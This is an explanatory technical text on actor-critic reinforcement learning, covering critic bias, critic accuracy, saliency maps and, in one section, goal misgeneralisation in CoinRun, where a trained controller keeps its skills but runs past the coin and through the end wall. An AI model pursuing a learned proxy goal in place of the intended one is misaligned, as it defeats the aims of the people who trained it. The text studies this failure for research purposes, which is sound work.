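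For policy gradient methods such as PPO, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, give the standard proof. The program subtracts a baseline b, usually the critic's estimate of the state value, from the return before updating the actor. If b does not depend on the action, its average contribution to the update is

Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline does affect how noisy the updates are. Suppose a single weight controls the junction policy, and increasing it makes going right more likely. With the policy at 80% right, a visit that goes right pushes the weight by 0.2 times the return minus the baseline, and a visit that goes left pushes it by −0.8 times the same quantity.

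| Baseline | Push after going right | Push after going left | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | −4.00 | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| 8.2 (correct value) | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 108.2 (100 too high) | −19.84 | 82.56 | 0.64 | 40.96 |

The average is the same in every row, so all three baselines eventually lead to the same policy. But with the baseline 100 too high, the program would need about 1,800 times as many visits to estimate the direction as precisely as with the correct value. A constant error in a critic may therefore make training much slower without changing the finished controller's preferences.

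### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

A deep Q-network's training target includes the highest of the estimates for the actions available in the next state. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value is overestimated, so the target tends to be too high. For example, if two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, the four equally likely pairs of estimates are (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). Their maxima are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the expected maximum is 0.5, although the true maximum is 0 and the errors average 0.

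Training then compounds this bias, because each target includes the estimate for the next state. If new errors add 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.9, the overestimate B settles at 4.5, the solution to B = 0.9 × (B + 0.5).

DDPG and SAC do not compute this maximum, but they train the actor to find actions with high estimates. Roditis and colleagues point out that the actor may then tend to choose actions that the critic overvalues. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces the bias to uncertainty in the critic's targets and proposes subtracting an amount that grows with this uncertainty.

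Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to estimate its value. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whichever action the first set selects, so the expected value in the example is 0, which is correct. Roditis and colleagues describe how Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep Q-networks by having the current network choose the action and the target network estimate its value. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are not independent and some bias remains.

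SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) use two critics and take the lower estimate. The table extends the example to more actions, all with a true value of 0, and gives the expected value of the highest estimate.

| Number of actions | One critic | Double Q-learning | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +0.88 | 0 | +0.37 |
| 18 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.99 |

Twin critics turn the overestimate into a small underestimate when there are two actions, but they barely help when there are 18, because there will probably be at least one action that both critics overestimate. A real critic tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so an actor has fewer independent chances to find an overestimated action than its number of possible actions suggests.

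Experiments have found that critics can both overestimate and underestimate returns. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3's twin critics can cause underestimation. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) measured bias in four simulated robot-arm tasks. When the physical conditions varied widely, SAC strongly overestimated returns despite its twin critics, while methods based on TD3 mostly had a bias close to zero or slightly negative. The level of a Q-value therefore depends partly on how much pessimism the algorithm's designers built in. A high Q-value is weaker evidence of a high return when the controller chose the action than when the action was picked at random, because the controller tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

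### Critics that fit their targets but not the returns

A critic can also predict its training targets well and still mispredict the reward. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues showed this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) for PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They trained controllers for simulated robots, collecting 2,048 steps of experience per round and training the critic on each batch ten times. They then compared the critic's predictions with its training targets and with the returns the controller actually earned.

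On data the critic had not trained on, its predictions were close to the targets but about 50% off the actual returns for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. On its training data, both errors were small. This suggests that the critic had fitted the returns in each small batch without learning to predict returns on new data.

A low training error is possible because the critic's own earlier prediction is part of the target:

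target = V_old(s) + Â

where Â is the estimated advantage. Suppose the critic values the state after a right turn at 7 instead of 10. The one-step target for the junction after that turn is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A critic that outputs 6.3 has no training error, but the return is 9.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested how much the critic reduced noise in the actor's updates. They computed the update many times from separate batches and measured how well the results agreed. They did this with the trained critic as the baseline, with no baseline, and with a much more accurate value function fitted to five million steps from the current policy. At the usual batch size, the trained critic improved agreement only slightly over no baseline, while the more accurate function improved it far more. But controllers trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. They did not explain why such a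 small reduction in noise made such a large difference, and asked whether the critic has some other role in training.

### How a wrong critic misleads the actor

Errors that differ between states can do more than add noise. In the basic actor-critic method, which *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) sets out for beginners, one temporal-difference error updates both the critic and the actor. Suppose the critic gives the junction its correct value of 8.2 but values the state after a right turn at 7 instead of 10. A right turn then produces

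δ = 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 8.2 = −1.9

instead of +0.8, and the update makes the better action less likely.

The policy can still learn to make the correct turn. A left turn produces an error of 5 − 8.2 = −3.2, so left turns push the policy towards turning right more strongly than right turns push it away. Averaged over many visits, the policy still shifts towards turning right, but at about a third of the correct speed. The average direction reverses only if the critic values the state after the right turn at less than about 5.6, as in the earlier example, where the value was 5.

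PPO's advantage estimate also corrects part of the critic's mistake by including later temporal-difference errors. When the reward of 10 arrives, the error for that step is 10 − 7 = 3. With λ = 0.95, which Ilyas and colleagues used in their experiments, the estimate for the right turn becomes −1.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 3 ≈ 0.67, close to the correct 0.8. The correction is weaker when the reward is further away. If the reward were 20 steps away and the critic made the equivalent mistake all along the route, the later terms would cancel only about 36% of the error. Raising λ to 1 would cancel all of it but make the estimates noisier.

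Even a constant error can distort the actor's updates if one of the actions ends the episode. Suppose the critic's outputs for the junction and for the state after the right turn are both 100 too high. A right turn gives 0.9 × 110 − 108.2 = −9.2. A left turn ends the episode, so there is no next-state estimate to inflate, and the result is 5 − 108.2 = −103.2. The gap in favour of going right grows from 4 to 94. The proof that constants do not matter applies to the critic's output as a baseline, but here the critic also supplies the prediction for the next state.

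A critic's value estimates are likely to contain errors because the policy keeps changing. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) separates the error caused by the critic lagging behind the policy from the error caused by the network being unable to represent the true values exactly. More critic training can reduce the lag but cannot remove the second error.

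### Better critics, and maps of their training

Later experiments showed that critics can be more accurate than those of 2018. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) periodically copied the critic and added small random changes to the weights of half the copies and large ones to the rest. They kept whichever critic had the lowest error on a batch of stored experience. Over 25 runs per method, the average return rose by 26% for PPO and 19% for TD3. When they compared the PPO critics' predictions with the actual returns of 1,000 complete episodes, the critics from the search had consistently lower errors.

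In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) took a basic policy gradient method, without PPO's limit on policy changes, and raised the number of critic updates per round from 1 to 50 or more. The method then matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two more complex ones. Wang et al. argue that the critic needs many updates because a small change in a policy can change its true value abruptly, whereas a network's output changes smoothly with its weights. In their tests, the critic's average error shrank until it fluctuated around zero. However, they measured the error only at the start of episodes, and positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, so the critic may still have been wrong about many individual states.

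*Privy to the Foil* (2026) found that a PPO critic's predictions in language-model training still scattered widely around measured values.

Researchers have also tried to diagnose critics by mapping how they train. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*, recorded a critic's weights after every training episode. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to select two directions d₁ and d₂. They then computed the critic's loss L on a grid around the final weights w:

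f(x, y) = L(w + x·d₁ + y·d₂)

A critic's targets normally change as the policy does, so one study fixed the states and temporal-difference targets to those of the last episode. It then plotted the critic's loss as a surface, called a loss landscape, and drew the path of the critic's weights during training on it. When a controller learned to balance a pole on a cart, the surface was a smooth slope and the path ran down it. When the same algorithm failed to stabilise a spacecraft, the surface had two peaks and two basins, and the path crossed from one basin into the other.

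A follow-up, *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026), mapped the loss of a SAC critic whose actor did stabilise a spacecraft, and found a single broad basin. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning for Post-Capture Control in Space Debris Removal* (Liu, 2026) added a map of the actor's loss and a plot of which states produce large temporal-difference errors. The plot may be more useful for explaining behaviour because it links the critic's errors to particular situations.

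The landscapes can help explain why training succeeded or failed, but their features do not have a fixed meaning. In the first study, the failed spacecraft controller had a larger area of low loss around the final weights than the successful cart controller, but in the follow-up a large area accompanied success. The height of the surface measures error against fixed targets that the critic helped to produce. Ilyas and colleagues found that this kind of error can be small even when the predictions are far from the actual returns, so a smooth area of low loss is not evidence that the critic's values are correct.

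### Accurate totals and wrong differences

The size of a critic's error in predicting returns can be a poor guide to how much that error affects behaviour, because actions depend on differences between values. Of the five methods Roditis and colleagues compared on Ant, their SAC variant had the largest gap between predicted and actual returns, yet it earned the highest return. They note that an error that shifted every action's value by the same amount would not change how the controller ranks actions, but they did not test whether the errors took this form. Part of the gap may not be error, because SAC's critics include the entropy bonus and the effects of exploration, while the measured returns counted only reward and came from a policy without random actions. Accuracy is not irrelevant, though, since several methods with smaller gaps earned higher returns on Walker2d.

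Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, found critics that predicted returns well but got the differences in return between actions wrong. In the simulation, eight agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire together, and each has 20 possible actions. The critic estimates the team's return for each action that one agent could take. An action's credit is its advantage, calculated from these estimates.

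The simulator can restore any saved moment, along with the state of its random number generator. Moghaddasi used this to try each of an agent's 20 actions from the same moment, with the same sequence of random events, and ran each attempt to the end of the episode. He repeated this with 16 different sequences to measure each action's credit directly.

The four critics that Moghaddasi tested explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training. A critic can predict the return well and still misjudge individual actions because chance events in the fire can affect the return far more than one agent's action does. The training data also contain only the outcome of the action the agent took, so the critic estimates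 the values of the other 19 actions from what it learned at other moments.

Because of these errors, teams trained on the critic's credit did no better than teams whose members all received the same reward. When Moghaddasi instead trained teams on each agent's immediate contribution, computed by replaying one step without that agent, a measure of how much of the map burned and for how long fell from 26.6% to 20.9%. It is still unknown whether the critics ranked the actions correctly, because even 256 replays per action gave results too noisy to establish the true order.

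### Inaccurate critics can still be useful

An inaccurate critic can still help. Ilyas and colleagues trained controllers that did far better with a critic than without one, even though the critic's predictions on Walker2d were about 50% off.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested this directly while keeping the policy fixed. At each step the policy proposed four actions, the experimenters ran each distinct one in a copy of the environment, and the critic estimated the value of each resulting state. Choosing the action with the highest value gave a success rate of 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for choosing the action the policy proposed most often. Yet when the critic gave two actions different values, it ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

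The size of the gaps explains much of this. Half of them were no larger than 0.008, and among the largest quarter the critic was right 71% of the time. The critic correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal actions makes little difference to the outcome, so a critic can improve decisions by being right about the few choices that matter. A large gap is therefore better evidence than a small one that two actions really differ, but the wildfire critics show that its size still needs checking against what happens when the controller takes each action.

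## When the actor and the critic pursue different goals

A critic can give its highest values to one place while the actor heads for another. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in a PPO controller whose actor and critic shared a trunk. The controller behaved as intended in its training levels, but in altered levels the actor kept moving past the point that the critic valued most. Using the critic's values to predict where the controller was heading would have given the wrong answer.

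### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained a controller for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The controller still avoided the hazards, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

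They call this goal misgeneralisation: in unfamiliar situations, a controller keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. A controller that gets stuck or dies has a different problem, a failure of capability. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) × η(R)

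p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and measures how likely a controller pursuing R would be to produce τ. The second runs over fixed rules d that link observations to actions. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each candidate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the controller earns little reward in the new situation and the reward functions explain τ better on average than the fixed rules do.

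In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The sums are impractical to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the diagnosis there depends on observing the controller's behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

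A controller that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin often lies on its route. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Making the coin invisible barely changed their controller's reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained another controller, which collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained controller did slightly better because it avoided hazards. But in the original experiment, the controller missed the coin less often than it would have if it couldn't see it, so the coin may have had a small effect.

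Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. One commenter on the experimenters' earlier account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the graph as showing a drop to about a third. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for their controller to collect coins anywhere. The network could evidently learn to go to the coin. But when the coin never moved, going to it earned the same reward as going to the end of the level, so training did not favor going to the coin.

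### What the critic responded to

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor ignored the coin even though the critic valued it. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

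Averages can hide an effect that appears only in some scenes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, used a stricter comparison on a PPO critic for the game Crafter. They changed only one thing in a state and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. The same comparison in CoinRun would show whether adding a coin to a particular scene changes the critic's value estimate for that scene.

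Langosco and colleagues also computed the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as strongly as the coin. Such maps have their own problems, and the researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. When jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's value estimate through one test episode, it rose far more as the character approached the end wall than in response to the coin.

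They also tested a CoinRun controller from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In ordinary levels, the controller's critic had appeared to assign value to the coin, but after the coin was moved, the actor also ran past it.

### Through the wall

In an ordinary level, moving right leads to the end wall, so the two goals produce the same behavior. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall. An actor that headed for the states to which its critic assigned the highest values would stop at the wall or come back to it.

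In the plotted episode, the critic's value estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been during training. The actor went through the wall and kept going right, as it did in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If those cases were independent, a controller that stopped there more than 2.6% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of never stopping.

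Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic gave high values to places near the wall, which was always next to the coin in training. PPO used the critic's values to train the actor. Since getting closer to the wall nearly always meant moving right, the actor could do well by moving right, whether or not it detected the wall. Each proxy works only while the coin is next to the wall and the wall is to the right.

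The two heads received the same features from the trunk, so the difference must come from how each head processed them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend towards different solutions when several fit the training data equally well. They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true values.

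The phrase "proxy of a proxy" may oversimplify how the actor learned. PPO's advantage estimates include the rewards that the controller received, so the actor learned from the coin's reward as well as from the critic. The experiment shows how the actor and critic differed after training, but not that the actor acquired its behaviour by copying the critic's mistake.

### Whether a value peak is a goal

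In the training levels, a perfect critic would also have assigned its highest values to positions beside the wall. Values rise towards the end of a level because the reward is closer and fewer dangers remain. The discount factor was 0.999, as in the Ninja example, so a coin that the controller is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 9.0. An 80% chance of surviving the hazards on the way would lower that to about 7.2.

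The peak in value at the wall is therefore a forecast of reward, and it is wrong in a test level with no coin there. A low value beyond the wall may be right, since a policy that keeps moving right will not find a coin there. On this reading, the critic predicted the reward the controller would receive, and its prediction did not imply that the actor should stop at the wall.

A state's value also does not show which way to move, just as the critic's code on the assembly line did not show whether to accept or reject a part. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a fork in the road with two possible goals at the same distance. In CoinRun, a place five steps to the left of the wall and another five steps to the right could have equal values but require opposite moves. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) makes the related point about Q-values that if several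 policies are equally good, the value of a state does not show which path the controller will follow.

There is still a case for treating the peak as a kind of goal, because of how values affect training. Suppose the critic outputs 10 at the wall and 2 beyond it, and there is no reward. The temporal-difference errors are then

going through the wall: 0 + 0.999 × 2 − 10 ≈ −8.0

staying at the wall: 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01

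If training had continued in these levels, the updates would have strongly discouraged the actor from going through the wall. The peak in the critic's value estimates would have been a target for the actor, at least until the critic learned that the wall no longer predicted a reward.

But no such training took place. The episode ended when the character touched the coin, and the coin stood next to a solid wall, so training never included what lay beyond the wall or any comparison between stopping there and going through. An actor that had learned to approach the wall would not have needed to learn to stop there, and might have walked through it just as reliably. The critic's low values beyond the wall are also for scenes unlike any it was trained on.

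This weakens Langosco and colleagues' conclusion that the actor had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall. The result also fits an actor that had learned to approach the wall but had no training in what to do after reaching it. Armstrong and colleagues saw their controller jump repeatedly against a solid end wall with the coin just behind it, which fits both accounts too.

Further experiments could separate them:

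- The character could start in open ground with the end wall on its left. An actor that had learned to approach the wall should go left, and one that had learned to move right should leave the wall behind.
- Some training episodes could start beyond a permeable wall, with the coin in its usual place. If the actor still walked through walls in new levels and did not return, a lack of training there could not be the explanation.
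- The critic could choose the actions. At each step, the experimenters would try every action in a copy of the game and take the one leading to the state with the highest value. If the character then stayed at the wall, the critic's values would be enough to produce wall-seeking behaviour, even though the actor does not behave that way.

Researchers can also score a controller on the goal they suspect it of pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with a mouse in a maze where the intended goal was a piece of cheese. The evaluation used a separate reward, never used in training, for the first time the mouse reached the corner. The scores suggested that controllers that missed the cheese could still find their way to the corner. A low score on the original task could also result from a loss of skill, so this result is stronger evidence of a different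 goal.

### Disagreement in other systems

Later work has found other mismatches between a critic's information and an actor's behaviour. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one critic is used for many levels that it cannot distinguish. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. The first action is best in both. If the policy picks each action equally often and the two levels are equally common, the correct values are 0.8 for the easy level and 0.2 for the hard one, but the critic can only output their average, 0.5.

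| Sampled action | Reward | Advantage with the shared value | Advantage with the level's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action, easy level | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Best action, hard level | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With the shared value, an update makes the worst action more likely after the first sample and the best action less likely after the second. These errors cancel on average, and Liu, Meng and colleagues prove that the policy in this simple setting still ends up at the best action, though its route there can be much less direct. When they gave the critic, but not the actor, a label identifying each training level, average scores on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games rose by 40.8%. The label lets the critic base its values on information the actor never receives, so those values may be an even poorer guide to what the actor responds to.

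*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models that act as agents. The experimenters trained linear probes to read from the model's activations which of several actions had the higher value, then compared that ranking with the model's choices. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they estimated the value of each possible click from 40 sampled continuations. The probes could recover information about which actions were better, but the model's choices did not reliably follow it. Unlike the critic in the CoinRun result, the probes had not helped to train the model.

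### What "the controller's goal" refers to

The actor and critic have different training objectives, and neither objective is simply to maximise reward. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents them as two players in a causal game, a diagram of which choices affect which outcomes. The actor chooses an action a, which leads to a state and a reward r. The critic chooses a function Q that predicts the reward. Their payoffs are

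actor: Q(a)

critic: −(r − Q(a))²

The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction from the critic, while the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Yet together they seem to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler diagram with a single reward-maximising agent might also describe the pair. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved that it does.

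For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 1 and another gives nothing. Going left leads to the rewarded state 20% of the time, and going right leads there 90% of the time. The best critic predicts 0.2 for left and 0.9 for right, so the actor goes right. If the two states swap rewards, the best predictions become 0.8 and 0.1, and the actor goes left. A single agent that maximised expected reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this is true for any rewards and probabilities in the game, so the single-agent description correctly predicts how the pair responds when either changes.

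The proof assumes that the critic always predicts perfectly, even after a change. If the critic keeps its old predictions of 0.2 and 0.9 when the rewards swap, the actor still goes right and earns 0.1 on average instead of 0.8. The pair then no longer behaves like an agent that maximises reward. The CoinRun controller was in a similar situation during testing, because the coin had moved and nothing was updating either network. The game also has only one step, and it describes the state that training would settle into, not the learning process. Its actor follows the critic's predictions directly, which resembles DDPG more than PPO.

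In CoinRun, "the controller's goal" can therefore mean at least three things: reaching the coin, which the reward function specifies; reaching the wall, where the critic's values peak; or moving right, which the actor appears to be trying to do. Describing the actor and critic as a single agent adds a claim about the two together, but that description applies only while the critic's predictions stay accurate.

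Shah, Varma and colleagues define goals through behaviour, which avoids choosing between parts of the network. A controller's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the controller performs that task well there, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. In the training levels, the behaviour was consistent with all three goals. When the coin was moved, it was no longer consistent with collecting the coin, and when the wall was permeable, it was no longer consistent with staying at the wall.

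This kind of description can be uninformative if the goal is too permissive. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as a rational agent if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally. "Move right" is more informative because it predicts that the controller will pass through the wall, and it would have been wrong if the controller had stopped there.

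## Saliency maps for actions and for values

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the output the researcher chooses. A map of the actor's output shows what affects the choice of action, while a map of the critic's output shows what affects the estimate of future reward. In the CoinRun experiment, a saliency map of the critic highlighted the end wall, yet the actor ran straight through it. A deep Q-network's maps are harder to interpret because it uses the same outputs to estimate future reward and to choose actions.

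### Blurring one patch at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made separate saliency maps for the actor and the critic. They trained controllers with A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. Each network took in one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at a time, and a memory module carried over information from earlier frames. The actor and critic shared every layer except the last, which had one output for each action and one for the state value.

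To find out how much a part of the frame matters, the program blurs it and runs the network again. It builds the altered frame I′ pixel by pixel:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask whose values are highest at the chosen point and fade towards 0 around it. The result is the original frame with one blurry patch. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its position less certain. A plain grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might treat as a new object.

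The program then measures how far the outputs have moved:

actor saliency = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

critic saliency = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here ℓ is the list of the actor's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. The program repeats this for one point in every 5×5 block of pixels, which takes 256 blurred frames per map. It then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the screen.

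At the junction, the actor's logits are 0 for left and 1.39 for right, which give an 80% chance of going right. Suppose that blurring a road sign changes both logits to about 0.7, so the actor chooses at random. Suppose the blurring also lowers the critic's estimate from 8.2 to 7. The sign's actor saliency is then about 0.5 and its critic saliency about 0.7. These numbers are in different units, so they do not show that the sign affects the critic more than the actor.

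The actor formula can also give a high score to a blur that has no effect on the policy. If a blur raises both logits by 2, the score is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4, but the chance of going right is still 80%, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

### What the actor and critic maps seemed to reveal

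In Pong, the trained controller won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the controller's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the controller had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved in the same way.

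The actor and critic maps often differed. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien the controller was about to attack, while the critic's map still highlighted one the controller had just destroyed. By the time the controller fired, the critic's map had moved to the new target. In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks to bounce the ball behind it. The critic's map was nearly blank until shortly before the tunnelling began, then highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames. The actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle during training. These differences fit Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors and critics store different information.

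Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could expose networks that they had set up to rely on a shortcut. They trained networks to copy an expert's moves and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's move. Control networks got random hints. Both kinds of network played at or above human level, and their play looked the same, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them. When 31 students watched videos of one network of each kind, 35% picked the control network as the more robust player, compared with 58% when the videos included saliency maps.

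The hint-pixel test shows that the method can find a cue that a network relies on. It doesn't confirm the accounts of aiming and tunnelling, which also include claims about what the network does with the highlighted objects.

### One number for the state and the action

Each output of a deep Q-network is the sum of the state value and the action's advantage, so a saliency map of that output can reflect either. Suppose a lamp at the junction lights up when the controller will get a bonus of 3 for leaving in either direction. With the lamp lit, the correct action values are 8 for left and 12 for right. If an experimenter blurs the lamp and the network responds as if it were off, its estimates fall to 5 and 9. Under the 80/20 policy, the state value falls from 11.2 to 8.2, but the advantages stay at −3.2 and +0.8. A saliency map of the Q-value for going right would highlight the lamp, although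 the controller goes right whether the lamp is on or off.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give an example from chess. White's best move traps two black pieces and does not involve White's queen. But removing the queen makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so earlier methods marked the queen as important to the move.

Their method, SARFA, short for "specific and relevant feature attribution", tries to highlight only what matters to the chosen action â. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences, and measures how much the preference for â falls when the program alters a feature and so changes the state from s to s′:

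P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a))

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

A change that affects every action equally leaves P as it was, so Δp is 0. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. The method also checks relevance, meaning that the change should not mainly affect the other actions. It computes the same kind of preferences among the other actions only, and measures how far they have moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The final score S combines the two parts:

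K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

With only two actions, the chosen action has just one alternative, so K is always 1. The table therefore adds a third exit to the junction, the road back. A sign points to the reward on the right, and a barrier makes going back less attractive. With everything visible, the Q-values are 8 for left, 12 for right and 7 for back.

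| Feature blurred | New Q-values (left, right, back) | Half the squared change in all Q-values | Fall in Q for right | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5, 9, 4 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Sign | 8, 9, 7 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Barrier | 8, 12, 11 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The squared change, the formula of Greydanus and colleagues applied to Q-values, ranks the lamp first even though the lamp does not affect the choice. The fall in the chosen action's Q-value, a measure from earlier work by Iyer and colleagues, gives the lamp and the sign the same score. SARFA ranks the sign first and gives the lamp a score of zero. The barrier's score would have been 0.41 without the relevance term, so the term lowers that score only moderately.

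SARFA scores also depend on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, the sign's score would fall from 0.47 to about 0.0001, because the preference for going right would be almost 100% with or without the sign.

Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps. They did worse with the other maps than with none, solving 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25% with maps made by the method of Iyer and colleagues. However, the moves came from the chess engine Stockfish, so the study measured how useful the maps were to people rather than how well they described a trained network.

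SARFA removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only in combination. It also can't show that an empty square is important, and removing a piece may create a position that could never occur in a game.

### Testing maps against the network

A map can look convincing to people without matching what the network computes. Huber, Limmer and André therefore tested maps against the networks themselves in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021). They trained deep Q-networks on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used them to compare SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a solid colour and records the chosen action's Q-value. RISE and LIME cover many parts of the image at once, in different combinations, and work out each part's importance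 from the results.

Their main test starts with the whole image hidden. The program uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map marks as most important, and records the output for the action that the network chose from the full image. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran the test once with the Q-value and once with the advantage, to separate the pixels that matter to the value of the state from those that matter to the choice of action. They also ran it with the pixels hidden by black and by random noise. Each version covered 1,000 states per game. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man.

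| Output measured, and how pixels were hidden | Occlusion | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.03 | −0.22 |

With black pixels, occlusion was best at finding what affects the Q-value and SARFA at finding what affects the advantage. SARFA also had the highest advantage results in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though not in Breakout. The difference is also visible in the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at. The other methods regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good sign of how valuable the state is, but none of the SARFA maps did. However, the Q-value test does not measure the state value alone, because a Q-value also contains the advantage.

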